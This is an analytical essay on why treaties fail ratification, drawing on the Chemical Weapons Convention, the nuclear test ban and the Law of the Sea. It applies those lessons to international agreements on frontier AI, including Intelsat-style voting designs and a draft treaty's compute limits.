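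Because the Senate never voted, nobody can say how many of the 34 senators objected to particular terms and how many objected to any international authority. Some may have followed their party in an election year. The case still shows that repairing a treaty's stated defects does not guarantee approval. A repair wins over critics who sincerely objected to the terms, as the allied governments did, but it can come too late, after new critics have found other reasons to object.

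### Why broad support was not enough

The committee's 2007 report lists letters supporting the treaty from 31 organisations, including oil producers, shipping companies, telephone companies, the tuna industry and the World Wildlife Fund. The five organisations that wrote in opposition were all conservative or free-market groups.

But few of the convention's supporters urgently needed it. The Navy was already using the sea lanes, and undersea cables already carried the telephone companies' traffic. Seabed mining was still years from making money. The Chamber of Commerce paid for a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal on the day of Kerry's first hearing, but its members wanted many other things from the same senators. A Republican who voted no would disappoint them but not necessarily lose their support.

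The opponents were fewer but cared more. The Coalition to Preserve American Sovereignty (2012), an alliance of conservative groups and retired officers, celebrated the count of 34 opposing senators as a victory for its campaign. Such groups treated the treaty as a test of whether a senator would defend American independence, and a Republican who failed it could expect to be attacked for it in the next primary election. They also needed to persuade only just over a third of the Senate to block the treaty.

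In the 2023–24 Congress, Murkowski and another Republican, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, joined five Democrats in sponsoring a resolution supporting ratification, but it made little progress. Bellinger told the South China Morning Post that the Senate was unlikely to approve the convention soon, because the chamber had "far fewer internationally minded Republicans" than 15 years earlier.

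## What separates rejected treaties from approved ones

The European Defence Community, the test ban and the Law of the Sea Convention would each have required a country to give up some control over its security or resources. Each was left undecided for months or years, and each had opponents who cared more about the result than most supporters did. These features are plausible causes of failure, but three failures aren't enough to confirm that, because approved treaties may have had the same features.

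Studying only rejected treaties can make a provision look like a cause of rejection even when it is just as common in approved ones. Suppose a legislature has voted on 40 treaties and rejected four, three of which allowed foreign inspections. If 27 of the 36 approved treaties also allowed inspections, then the legislature rejected three of the 30 treaties with inspections and one of the ten without. The rate is one in ten either way, so these votes give no reason to blame inspections.

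Governments also decide which treaties a legislature gets to vote on. In *An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior*, Kelley and Pevehouse note that Barack Obama, as a senator, joined a letter urging President Bush to send the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty to the Senate, but as president he had still not sent it by 2012. Peake, Krutz and Hughes (2012), in *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making*, found that in his first three years Obama made executive agreements about as often as earlier presidents but used treaties far less. If presidents hold back the treaties they expect to lose, the Senate's voting record makes it look more willing to approve treaties than it is. Negotiators may also drop terms that they expect a legislature to refuse, and those terms never appear in the record.

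### The Uppsala study of 128 agreements

*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) compares ratified and unratified treaties to look for what explains the ratification gap. It uses a database of 128 arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The researchers did the work at a two-day event in April 2026, so it is a first look at the data rather than a finished study.

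A few agreements account for most of the gap between signing and ratification. The researchers put the gap at 28 percent for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 percent for the Arms Trade Treaty, which 33 states had signed but not ratified. They then compared the gap with three features of each agreement: the number of verification mechanisms, as a rough measure of how intrusive the checks were; whether it had procedures for compliance and disputes; and whether it was bilateral or multilateral.

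None of the three had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, so any pattern in the data could easily be due to chance. Agreements with more verification even had slightly smaller gaps. Andersson Sundén and colleagues concluded that a treaty's design is a poor guide to whether signatories will ratify it, and that domestic politics is probably what matters. The claim about domestic politics rests on earlier research and individual cases, mostly American ones, and they acknowledge that it does not come from the data.

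The data support a narrower conclusion than the first claim. The study did not measure how long an agreement lasts or how much it prohibits, although Deibel blamed the test ban's defeat on its being total and permanent. It also did not measure how members vote in a joint body, which was central to the dispute over the European army.

The gap also counts every signatory equally. The United States and China have signed the test ban treaty but not ratified it, and it cannot enter into force without them. By this measure the treaty is still a success, because only about 5 percent of its signatories have not ratified it. The United States never signed the Law of the Sea Convention itself, so its absence would not add to that treaty's gap. In an agreement on frontier AI, two missing ratifications could matter more than forty others.

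Most agreements also have little or no gap, so there are few cases in which to detect an effect. One of the largest gaps is misleading. The researchers gave the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a gap of 100 percent, while noting that its negotiators had designed it to avoid a Senate vote. The deal had unusually extensive inspections, so if it was included in the calculation, it made verification look worse for ratification than it was.

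Governments probably accept intrusive inspections mostly in treaties they already want, so inspections could make some legislatures less willing to approve a treaty even if no such effect appears in the figures.

A larger study, of more than 200 global environmental treaties, did find that design matters for ratification. In *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues found that treaties with specific obligations, such as numerical targets, attracted fewer ratifications. Treaties that offered members financial or technical help attracted more, as did those with procedures for settling disputes. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect.

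Neither study found that monitoring drives states away, and the two covered different kinds of treaties. This is useful evidence for drafters, though it mostly describes small and medium-sized states. The finding on assistance has the same limit, because technical help that may win over a developing country will not win over the US Senate. Bernauer and colleagues also warn that the hardest problems may never reach the treaty stage.

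*Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification* argues that when powerful states disagree about a treaty, each presses its dependent countries to take its side. A small state might therefore leave a treaty unratified to avoid offending a patron, even if its own parliament supports the treaty.

For the large states, design and domestic politics partly overlap as explanations, because the people who approve a treaty at home judge its terms. Republican senators who refused a permanent test ban were reacting to its design, but a different Senate might have reacted differently to the same text.

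### The chemical weapons treaty of 1997

Comparing two similar treaties can show more than averaging over 128 different ones. On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997). Two and a half years later it rejected the test ban. Clinton had submitted both treaties. Both times, Trent Lott led the Republican majority, Jesse Helms chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Jon Kyl led the opposition. Both treaties impose a complete ban, have no end date and provide for international inspectors.

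The Senate approved a permanent ban on chemical weapons, so permanence alone cannot explain why it rejected the nuclear test ban. Senators had less reason to fear the chemical weapons ban because the United States had committed in 1985 to destroying its own chemical weapons, and few people thought they were militarily useful. The United States had also stopped testing nuclear weapons, but it still relied on them for its defence.

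The chemical treaty also nearly failed. *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) is the fullest account, though Parachini had chaired a coalition that campaigned for the treaty. The Bush administration signed the treaty in January 1993. Clinton's officials then took ten months to settle a dispute over tear gas before sending it to the Senate, according to MIT Technology Review. They made little effort to get it approved in 1994, while Democrats still controlled the chamber. In September 1996 the Senate was about to vote when Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, wrote to Lott expressing reservations. The administration withdrew the treaty because it expected to lose.

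Seven months later the Senate approved the same text, so something else must explain the change. With the election over, Republicans no longer had to worry about giving Clinton a victory during a campaign. Madeleine Albright, the new secretary of state, made the treaty one of her two main goals in Congress and travelled to North Carolina to court Helms.

The convention also had a deadline. It had received its sixty-fifth ratification in October 1996, so it would take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, and countries outside it would then face economic penalties. The United States could legally join at any time afterwards, which is why the Heritage Foundation called the deadline artificial, but the delay would have cost American chemical companies money.

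Joseph Biden and Helms negotiated the terms of the Senate's consent and agreed on 28 conditions. One allowed the United States to give certain countries only medical aid under the treaty, according to the floor debate in the Congressional Record. Another requires the president to certify every year that an existing group of countries that controls chemical exports remains effective, according to the Arms Control Association. The conditions bound the American government without changing the treaty, so no foreign partner had to approve them. They also let senators who had hesitated in 1996 say they had improved the terms since then.

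Helms also wanted three independent foreign policy agencies merged into the State Department, a demand unrelated to the treaty. The administration agreed to a plan that satisfied him, and he let the treaty out of committee. Clinton gave Lott a letter promising to withdraw from the convention if it led to the spread of chemical weapons. Dole now endorsed the treaty, saying the conditions met his concerns. Lott kept his view private until the last day of debate and then voted yes, the only member of the Republican leadership to do so. Republican senators voted 29 to 26 in favor of the treaty.

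The chemical industry had an unusually direct interest in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The U.S. *Senate Executive Report 104-33* explains that the treaty makes commercial chemical producers declare their activities and admit international inspectors. Opponents warned that the inspectors would steal business secrets, but the companies' own lobby, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, campaigned for the treaty. Parachini thought few senators could dismiss the lobby's representatives without considering the political consequences.

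| | Chemical weapons, 1997 | Test ban, 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents who negotiated it | Reagan and Bush | Clinton |
| Industry most affected | In favour | None comparable |
| Date that forced a decision | 29 April 1997 | None |
| First scheduled vote | Administration withdrew the treaty | Senate went ahead |
| Conditions | 28, most of them new | Six safeguards, public since 1995 |
| Time to bargain over conditions | About ten weeks | Twelve days |
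| Lott's vote | Yes | No |
| Result | 74–26 | 48–51 |

Nearly every difference in the table favoured the chemical treaty, so comparing the two cases cannot show which differences decided the outcome. The most informative evidence is a forecast Parachini published in the autumn of 1997, just as the test ban reached the Senate. Parachini warned that the test ban had no Republican origins, no firm deadline and no industry support, all of which proved important, but wrongly expected the president to campaign vigorously for it from the start.

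The article also reported that Lott and the chairmen of the three relevant committees had voted against ending nuclear tests. So had Richard Lugar and John McCain, two of the chemical treaty's leading Republican supporters, four times in the 1990s. Both later voted against the test ban. A better campaign, more time and a longer list of conditions would probably have won some Republican votes in 1999, but these senators had objected to a ban itself long before there was a treaty. Their earlier votes on testing were a better guide to how they would vote on the treaty than their general support for arms control.

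### Party, ideology and the executive

Research on larger numbers of votes mostly emphasises party and ideology. According to Jeong's *Public Opinion and Senate Treaty Ratification* (2020), a 2006 article by DeLaet and Scott found that partisanship had become increasingly important in the Senate's arms control votes from 1960 to 2001. Jeong examined the votes on the test ban and New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia. In both cases the best predictor of a senator's vote was ideology, which political scientists estimate from the senator's whole voting record.

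Jeong also used national polls and census data to estimate opinion in each state. Estimated support for New START ranged from about 57 percent in Arkansas and Oklahoma to about 80 percent in Hawaii and Connecticut. A majority in every state supported the treaty, yet 26 senators opposed it. Public opinion influenced the vote indirectly, because conservative states elected conservative senators, who then voted according to their ideology.

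Ideology explains which senators opposed a given treaty better than it explains why one treaty passed and another failed. The Senate had about the same number of Republicans in 1997 and 1999, and most were the same people. Yet 29 of them voted for the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, and only four voted for the nuclear test ban in 1999. Their ideology can hardly have changed that much in two and a half years, so most of the difference must come from the treaties themselves or from how each side handled them.

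Some treaties stall without strong opposition. Kelley and Pevehouse argue that Senate time is scarce and that presidents and senators would rather spend it on domestic laws that win votes. They expect a president with a large majority to send the Senate fewer treaties, because that president can pass more valuable domestic laws instead. Their statistical analysis supports the idea that treaties compete with legislation for time. They cite the Law of the Sea Convention, which they say had the support of more than two thirds of the Senate. By July 2012, however, 34 senators had declared their opposition, enough to block approval.

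In *The Life and Death of International Treaties* (2004), Jeffrey Lantis studied cases from the United States, Canada and Germany. He compared approved agreements, including the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the treaty that created the European Union, with American failures such as the test ban and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Lantis concluded that the outcome depended mainly on the executive's strategy and on the electoral system, which affects how much a country's political leaders agree with one another.

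Different voting rules explain part of the contrast between NAFTA and the test ban. NAFTA went through Congress as ordinary legislation and won 61 votes in the Senate, six fewer than a treaty would have needed with every senator present. The effect of strategy is also hard to separate from the chances of approval, because presidents try harder when they think they can win. The chemical weapons treaty is better evidence that strategy matters, since the administration failed with a passive approach and succeeded with an active one. However, the electoral circumstances and the deadline changed at the same time.

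### How far the comparison with AI holds

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see a similar gap opening in AI. They cite an assessment in which companies had met, on average, 53 percent of their voluntary commitments to the White House. The parallel is loose because no legislature had to approve those commitments. A closer comparison has to consider how a treaty limiting frontier AI would differ from the arms control agreements in these studies.

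Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies own most frontier AI systems. The Uppsala researchers point out that a company might move abroad to escape a treaty, while an army cannot. As evidence, they cite Meta's decision to withhold a model from the European Union and a 2025 request by dozens of firms that Brussels delay its AI Act, but neither example involves a company leaving. Schwab's *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms*, a paper from the same Uppsala event, describes AI as geographically concentrated, which suggests that moving would be difficult. A treaty that covered all the leading countries would also leave fewer places to go. But a company's threat to relocate can influence a senator even if the company never moves.

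Private ownership of AI probably makes a treaty harder to approve, mainly because of what the companies would lose. Chemical producers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which banned weapons they did not sell and penalised countries that stayed out. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the developers' main product. Inspections would also raise fears about trade secrets. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect proprietary information. However, the developers do not all take the same position. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the November 2026 Paris Call for AI safety and security, while Google and Meta did not. If most developers came to want a treaty, opponents would lose one of their best arguments, though the Law of the Sea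 Convention shows that business support is not enough to win approval.

**Rapid change.** The Senate voted on the chemical treaty more than four years after it was signed. The chemistry of nerve gas hardly changed in that time, but AI developers now release more capable systems every few months, so a limit that looked sensible at signing could be meaningless, or far stricter than anyone intended, by the time of a vote. Negotiators could let a technical body adjust the limit later, but opponents of the Law of the Sea objected to this kind of change without a Senate vote. Negotiators could also leave the limit vague. The environmental evidence suggests this would attract more ratifications, but a vague limit would not restrain anyone.

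Rapid change could also help a treaty. A frightening new capability might persuade legislators that having no agreement is worse than having a demanding one. The Korean War similarly made a European army seem urgent in 1950, but the urgency had faded by the time France voted. Fast-moving technology probably makes approval harder in normal times and easier for a short period after a shock. This judgment rests on a few cases, and no large study has tested it.

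**Overlapping uses.** The same AI model can write commercial software and help plan a military operation. This overlap does not by itself prevent agreement. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons and lets the chemical industry operate under inspection.

The United States had already decided to give up chemical weapons before the Senate voted on the Chemical Weapons Convention, an advantage that an AI treaty would lack. President Nixon had likewise renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1974 the Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention with no votes against. That treaty has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years, so easy approval did not produce a reliable ban. No leading country has renounced advanced AI, and these countries' armed forces and companies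 expect to gain from it. The historical evidence on this point is fairly consistent and suggests that an AI treaty would be harder to approve than the chemical weapons treaty was.

The small number of leading AI states is the difference from the rejected treaties most likely to help an AI agreement win approval. With only two essential parties, the United States and China, negotiators could more easily balance the terms, which would address the complaint that other countries would keep doing what Americans had given up. The Senate approved several nuclear treaties with Moscow on this basis, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, START I and START II.

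But a treaty between two rivals depends on their relations at the time. In January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on a strategic arms treaty because Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, and the vote never took place. A crisis over Taiwan could block an AI agreement in the same way. Approval also works differently in China, where the Uppsala researchers attribute delays to strategic calculation and to bargaining among the foreign ministry, the armed forces and other agencies. Foreign negotiators would find it much harder to learn whether the Chinese military had agreed than to estimate the votes in the US Senate.

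## Deciding how much control to give a joint body

The French deputies who voted down the European army in 1954 faced three problems: West Germany would gain power relative to France, Britain would stay outside, and France could not easily take its army back. Any joint body can raise these problems, and legislators considering an AI agreement will also want to know which member gains relative power, which essential state stays outside, and whether they can take back what they gave. The answers depend on what the agreement places under joint control and who decides how to use it.

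### Four levels of control

| What governments share | What the joint body does | What a legislature gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Passes on test results and incident reports | Some secrecy about national projects |
| Inspection | Checks national projects against agreed standards | The power to keep foreign inspectors out |
| Licensing | Decides whether a large training run may start | The final say over what its own companies may build |
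| Development | Builds and owns advanced systems | Money, facilities and sometimes the right to build separately |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes possible institutions at every level of control. At the lowest level, the government institutes that test AI models would share their findings and tell one another which companies were about to start training. A legislature might have to require companies to report this information, but it would still make every decision about what they may build.

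For inspection, Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would set safety standards and check that national projects met them, at first through published documents and remote monitoring, and later perhaps by sending auditors into data centres. Alternatively, an international body could certify each country's regulator, which would inspect the companies itself. A legislature worried about foreign inspectors would accept certification more readily, but it would have to trust its rivals' regulators.

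Critics doubt that the nuclear model suits AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their objections, including the worry that AI develops faster than an international institution can respond. The idea still has political support. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. But the United States and China, which have most of the projects that such a body would inspect, did not sign (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

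Licensing would require countries to give up considerably more control, because a company could comply fully with its own country's law and still be refused a licence from abroad. The executive of the European Defence Community would have had similar power over weapons. Belfield proposes backing up the standards by allowing only countries with a certified regulator to import advanced chips.

A single worldwide development project would give a joint body the most control. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such a project would need a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination and could become powerful relative to any one of its members. However, a joint project need not be the only one. If members remain free to run their own projects, a shared laboratory requires a legislature to give up little more than its budget contribution, which is less than a licensing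 body would require. Opposition in a legislature will probably depend more on whether the project is exclusive than on whether it is joint.

### Voting rules and vetoes

A joint body that decides unanimously cannot bind a country against its government's will. This makes the treaty easier to ratify, but it also lets any member stop the body from acting. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives the main decisions to a council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council would need consensus for all "proactive" decisions. It would also approve special inspections of suspected violations. If approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either government could block an inspection of its own data centres.

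Majority voting lets the body act despite objections, so a country may have to accept decisions it voted against. Giving each country one vote favours small states, so large states usually prefer weighted voting, in which a country's votes reflect its contribution or its use of the system. The share of votes needed to pass a decision then determines which countries have a veto.

Suppose five countries set up a body to license large training runs. The leading AI country has 36 of the 100 votes, and the others have 20, 18, 14 and 12.

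| Votes needed to approve | Can the leader block alone? | Who can approve without the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | No | The next three countries, with 52 votes |
| At least 60 | No | All four others, with 64 votes |
| At least 67 | Yes | Nobody |
| All 100 | Yes, and so can every other member | Nobody |

A country has a veto if all the other countries' votes together fall short of the threshold. Raising the threshold from 60 to 67 therefore gives the leader a veto without changing anyone's votes. It also makes decisions easier for others to block, because the second country could now stop one with the help of either the third or the fourth.

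The leader could still lose its veto later. If new members received 12 percent of the votes and every existing share shrank in proportion, the leader's share would fall to about 32 percent. The other members would have 68 percent and could overrule it. A senator who wants a lasting veto has to check both the voting threshold and how the shares can change.

The value of a veto also depends on what happens when the members cannot agree. Deadlock stops a large training run if every such run needs the body's approval, but lets it proceed if runs are allowed unless the body objects. The revised seabed rules take the second approach to mining applications. Legislators who fear foreign interference with their own country's companies would want the same for AI, while those who fear a rival's reckless project would want deadlock to stop it, and many will have both fears.

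Governments can also leave daily decisions to an independent executive, whose officials take no instructions from any member. Such officials could refuse a licence within days, while a council of ministers might need months. Legislators dislike this arrangement because they have little control over the officials. As a compromise, the draft superintelligence treaty has a technical body make recommendations that the council can veto. But if a single government could block a recommendation, the technical body would again need unanimous consent.

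### Intelsat, 1964 to 1973

Governments have successfully pooled a strategically important technology before, through the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (Intelsat), which built and owned the first global system of communications satellites. In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar recount its history and propose it as a model for governing AI.

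The United States led in satellite communications and could have built a system alone. But President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race, and a system that reached the developing countries where the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for influence. American officials also expected that AT&T, the dominant telephone company, would otherwise build a private network serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global system with other nations, so it had approved the idea before negotiations with foreign governments began.

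The Americans negotiated only with the West Europeans, Canada, Japan and Australia. They avoided the United Nations because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays and developing countries to want one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. In August 1964, two years after Congress acted, the governments signed interim agreements that favoured the United States. In return, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later.

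Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, estimated from its telephone traffic. Later members could together take at most 17 percent of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. This limit was supposed to keep the American share at 50.5 percent or more. MacAskill and Hadshar put the initial American share at 60.1 percent, but 61 percent fits their other figures better, since it would have fallen to 50.6 percent, whereas 60.1 percent would have fallen to 49.9.

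The United States held over half the votes, so it could block any decision, but it could not pass the most important ones alone. Fourteen kinds of decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required the support of at least one European government. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the United States could then overrule the Europeans, but only with the support of other allies. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

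COMSAT managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and achieved global coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Talks on the permanent agreements began that year, and the agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the American share at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system, and gave each country one vote in a new assembly. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979. The agreements also set out a procedure for creating separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had forbidden. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

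Intelsat largely avoided the problems that troubled the French deputies. The United States gained most at first, but its partners had no system of their own to lose and knew they could renegotiate. The Soviet Union stayed outside and founded a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small and did not harm Intelsat's members. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so no legislature had to pool anything essential to its defence. The United States was also free to change its policy, and in 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat.

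### How well Intelsat fits AI

MacAskill and Hadshar define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Others have proposed modelling an AGI project on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or on CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat is a useful additional model because AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses but also matter a great deal to governments.

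MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat shows that a leading state can gain more by sharing a project than by acting alone. A shared AGI project could give the United States better access to foreign researchers and make its leadership more acceptable abroad, while its allies would get the technology and some say over its use. Weighted votes with higher thresholds for important decisions would leave the United States in control most of the time. A small group could start quickly under interim terms and postpone the hardest disputes. They claim only that this model deserves consideration, not that an international project is the right way to govern AGI.

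They acknowledge that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. AGI would have far more important military uses, so the United States might refuse to share it. They suggest limiting full access to a few close allies. Governments also developed much of the early satellite technology themselves, while private companies lead in AI. The United States now depends more on its allies, especially for the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that produce advanced chips. The allies therefore have reason to expect better terms than the Europeans got in 1964, but this dependence could also slow the negotiations.

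The comparison with Intelsat is also weaker because no member had a commercial satellite network to hand over in 1964, whereas AI companies already earn billions of dollars from the systems that a joint project would replace. In this respect, an AI project would be closer to the proposed European army, which would have absorbed France's existing army.

The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat's votes in the 1970s partly because the choices it cared about most, such as the type of satellite, came early. The most serious decisions about AI may instead come late, when the systems are most powerful. A leading state would then have little reason to give up votes, whatever it had promised. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance in AI grows.

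### Forethought's design for an AGI project

A later working note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), turns the Intelsat model into a detailed proposal, but warns that many of the specifics are probably wrong. The project would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for much larger training runs than the companies could otherwise afford. It would also act as a licensing body, since members would need its approval to train any model using more than 10²⁷ computing operations in total.

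The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Votes would follow ownership, and a simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could usually decide alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

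The second condition, separate approval by six founders, matters because the United States might otherwise be able to take major decisions alone. If every share carried a vote, the American 52 percent would fall nearly 15 percentage points short of two thirds. But companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent open to them, or if none of it had been sold yet, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. If only those shares counted toward the total, the United States would hold 67.5 percent, enough for two thirds without any ally. The draft treaty text attached to the proposal leaves out the founders' approval, and an allied parliament would have good reason to insist on restoring it.

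The proposal also includes physical safeguards in case the United States tries to seize the project. Half of the computing power would be outside American territory, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If it is technically feasible, the project would encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could use the models.

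The United States would gain the most relative power, since it would control most decisions in a project with few competitors. The other founders would average less than 2 percent of the votes each and would give up the right to develop the most advanced AI independently. Their parliaments might still accept these terms, because the likely alternative is American dominance with no votes for them. European governments accepted Intelsat's interim terms for much the same reason.

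Congress would have different objections. If each leader could use the switches alone, the prime minister of New Zealand could shut down a data centre in Texas. Enough senators to block a treaty opposed joining even the small seabed authority, and a foreign off switch would be much harder to defend. Forethought replies that American politicians would judge such terms differently if they believed AGI was close and other countries might take drastic action to avoid being shut out. That is plausible, but the design then depends on a change in political opinion that had not happened by December 2026.

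The founders would not include Taiwan or China, though both are essential. Forethought leaves out Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, to improve the chances that China will join. China could join later, but it would be buying a small share in a project with an American majority. If China refused and kept training its own models, members would cut off AI-related trade with it under the proposal, but they would still be racing against the rival they most feared.

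A legislature would find it difficult to reclaim its country's contribution. The founding treaty would be interim, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. This would give members a set date to renegotiate, as Intelsat's founders had. But the project would own everything it developed, and a country that left could not use the models without the consent of most founders. Its parliament could stop future payments, but the country would have to start again if it wanted its own AGI. The United States would be in a stronger position, because half the data centres and probably the main contractors would be on its territory.

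### Joint development by middle powers

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a project without the United States or China. It addresses "bridge powers", its term for countries that have substantial AI resources but cannot keep up with the frontier alone. By its figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Other countries risk losing access in a dispute if they rely on American or Chinese systems, and falling behind if they avoid them.

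Member countries would pool their computing power, data and researchers in a few central facilities. Their governments would supervise appointed leaders who ran the project day to day, to avoid the long search for consensus that has slowed other joint ventures. Members would share costs and benefits, possibly in proportion to what each contributed. The blueprint leaves the details to the founding members, including who could outvote whom.

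Which member would gain the most depends on how votes are allocated and where the central facilities are located. If votes were proportional to contributions, the largest economies would dominate. The countries that hosted the facilities would also benefit more than the others, because researchers and new companies would gather there. A parliament could not judge the project's effect on its country's relative power until the negotiators had settled both questions.

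The United States' absence is a greater difficulty, because the project would run on American chips. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, expects Washington to restrict chip sales if it takes the project seriously, and to offer individual members better terms for leaving. Britain, Japan and South Korea might not join, because they depend on the United States for security. Leicht proposes that the partners threaten to withhold the Dutch machines and other supplies that American chip companies need. This would be risky, and parliaments would have to be willing to face American retaliation.

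The resources may also be insufficient. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but many already work for American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) found that little of the top talent works in Europe and that European models were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Two of its contributors, Maximilian Negele and Lucia Velasco, also signed the blueprint.

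Cost estimates differ widely because they cover different things. The blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's rough estimate for a whole programme is $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on chips and data centres, about $65 billion on staff, and $80 billion on payments and subsidies to limit opposition at home.

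Leicht also identifies a conflict between keeping the partners together and keeping their parliaments in control. To stop members from leaving under American pressure, the project would commit most of the money and facilities in advance, and a country that left early would lose its investment. This protects the partners if an election changes another member's policy, but a hesitant legislature would want to be able to reverse course. A fixed contribution over four years would probably be easier to approve than one with no end date, although $500 billion would be a lot to commit even for that long. Leicht doubts that governments will attempt it.

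A much smaller project is already under way. On 2 December 2026, seven countries and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. It is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Five of the seven countries, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, also signed the European army treaty in 1952. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the laboratory will begin with more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year on public computers, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with the about 3 million chips Leicht's project would need.

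The founders plan to set up the laboratory as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a form that already exists in EU law, so they do not need a new treaty. Members are lending computing time and remain free to support their own AI companies. This kind of project is easy to join because a parliament that changed its mind would have little to take back. The laboratory will look for new research approaches instead of trying to match the spending of American companies, and its influence on frontier AI will depend on whether it finds one.

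## Deciding what to limit, how to check it and how long it lasts

A treaty that restricts AI development is harder to undo than a shared laboratory, from which a country can usually withdraw its computing time. This is because companies under the treaty give up work they would otherwise have done, while rivals may be continuing in secret. Before approving such a treaty, legislators will want to know what it forbids, how its members would detect cheating, and when the restrictions end.

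### The terms of the draft superintelligence treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Article I forbids member states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone else do so on their territory. The treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a system against that definition, so the treaty sets limits on training, which inspectors can measure, and presumes that anyone who exceeds them without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

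That measure is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Operations used in training | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | Nothing |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | A report in advance, then written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| More than 10²⁴ | A ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The upper limit is strict. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. Companies could keep running these models, but they could not train new ones with that many operations or use more than 10²³ operations to retrain an old one.

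The treaty would enforce the limits by controlling chips, measuring computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to place it in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Owners would keep their chips and could use them to run existing models. Monitors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

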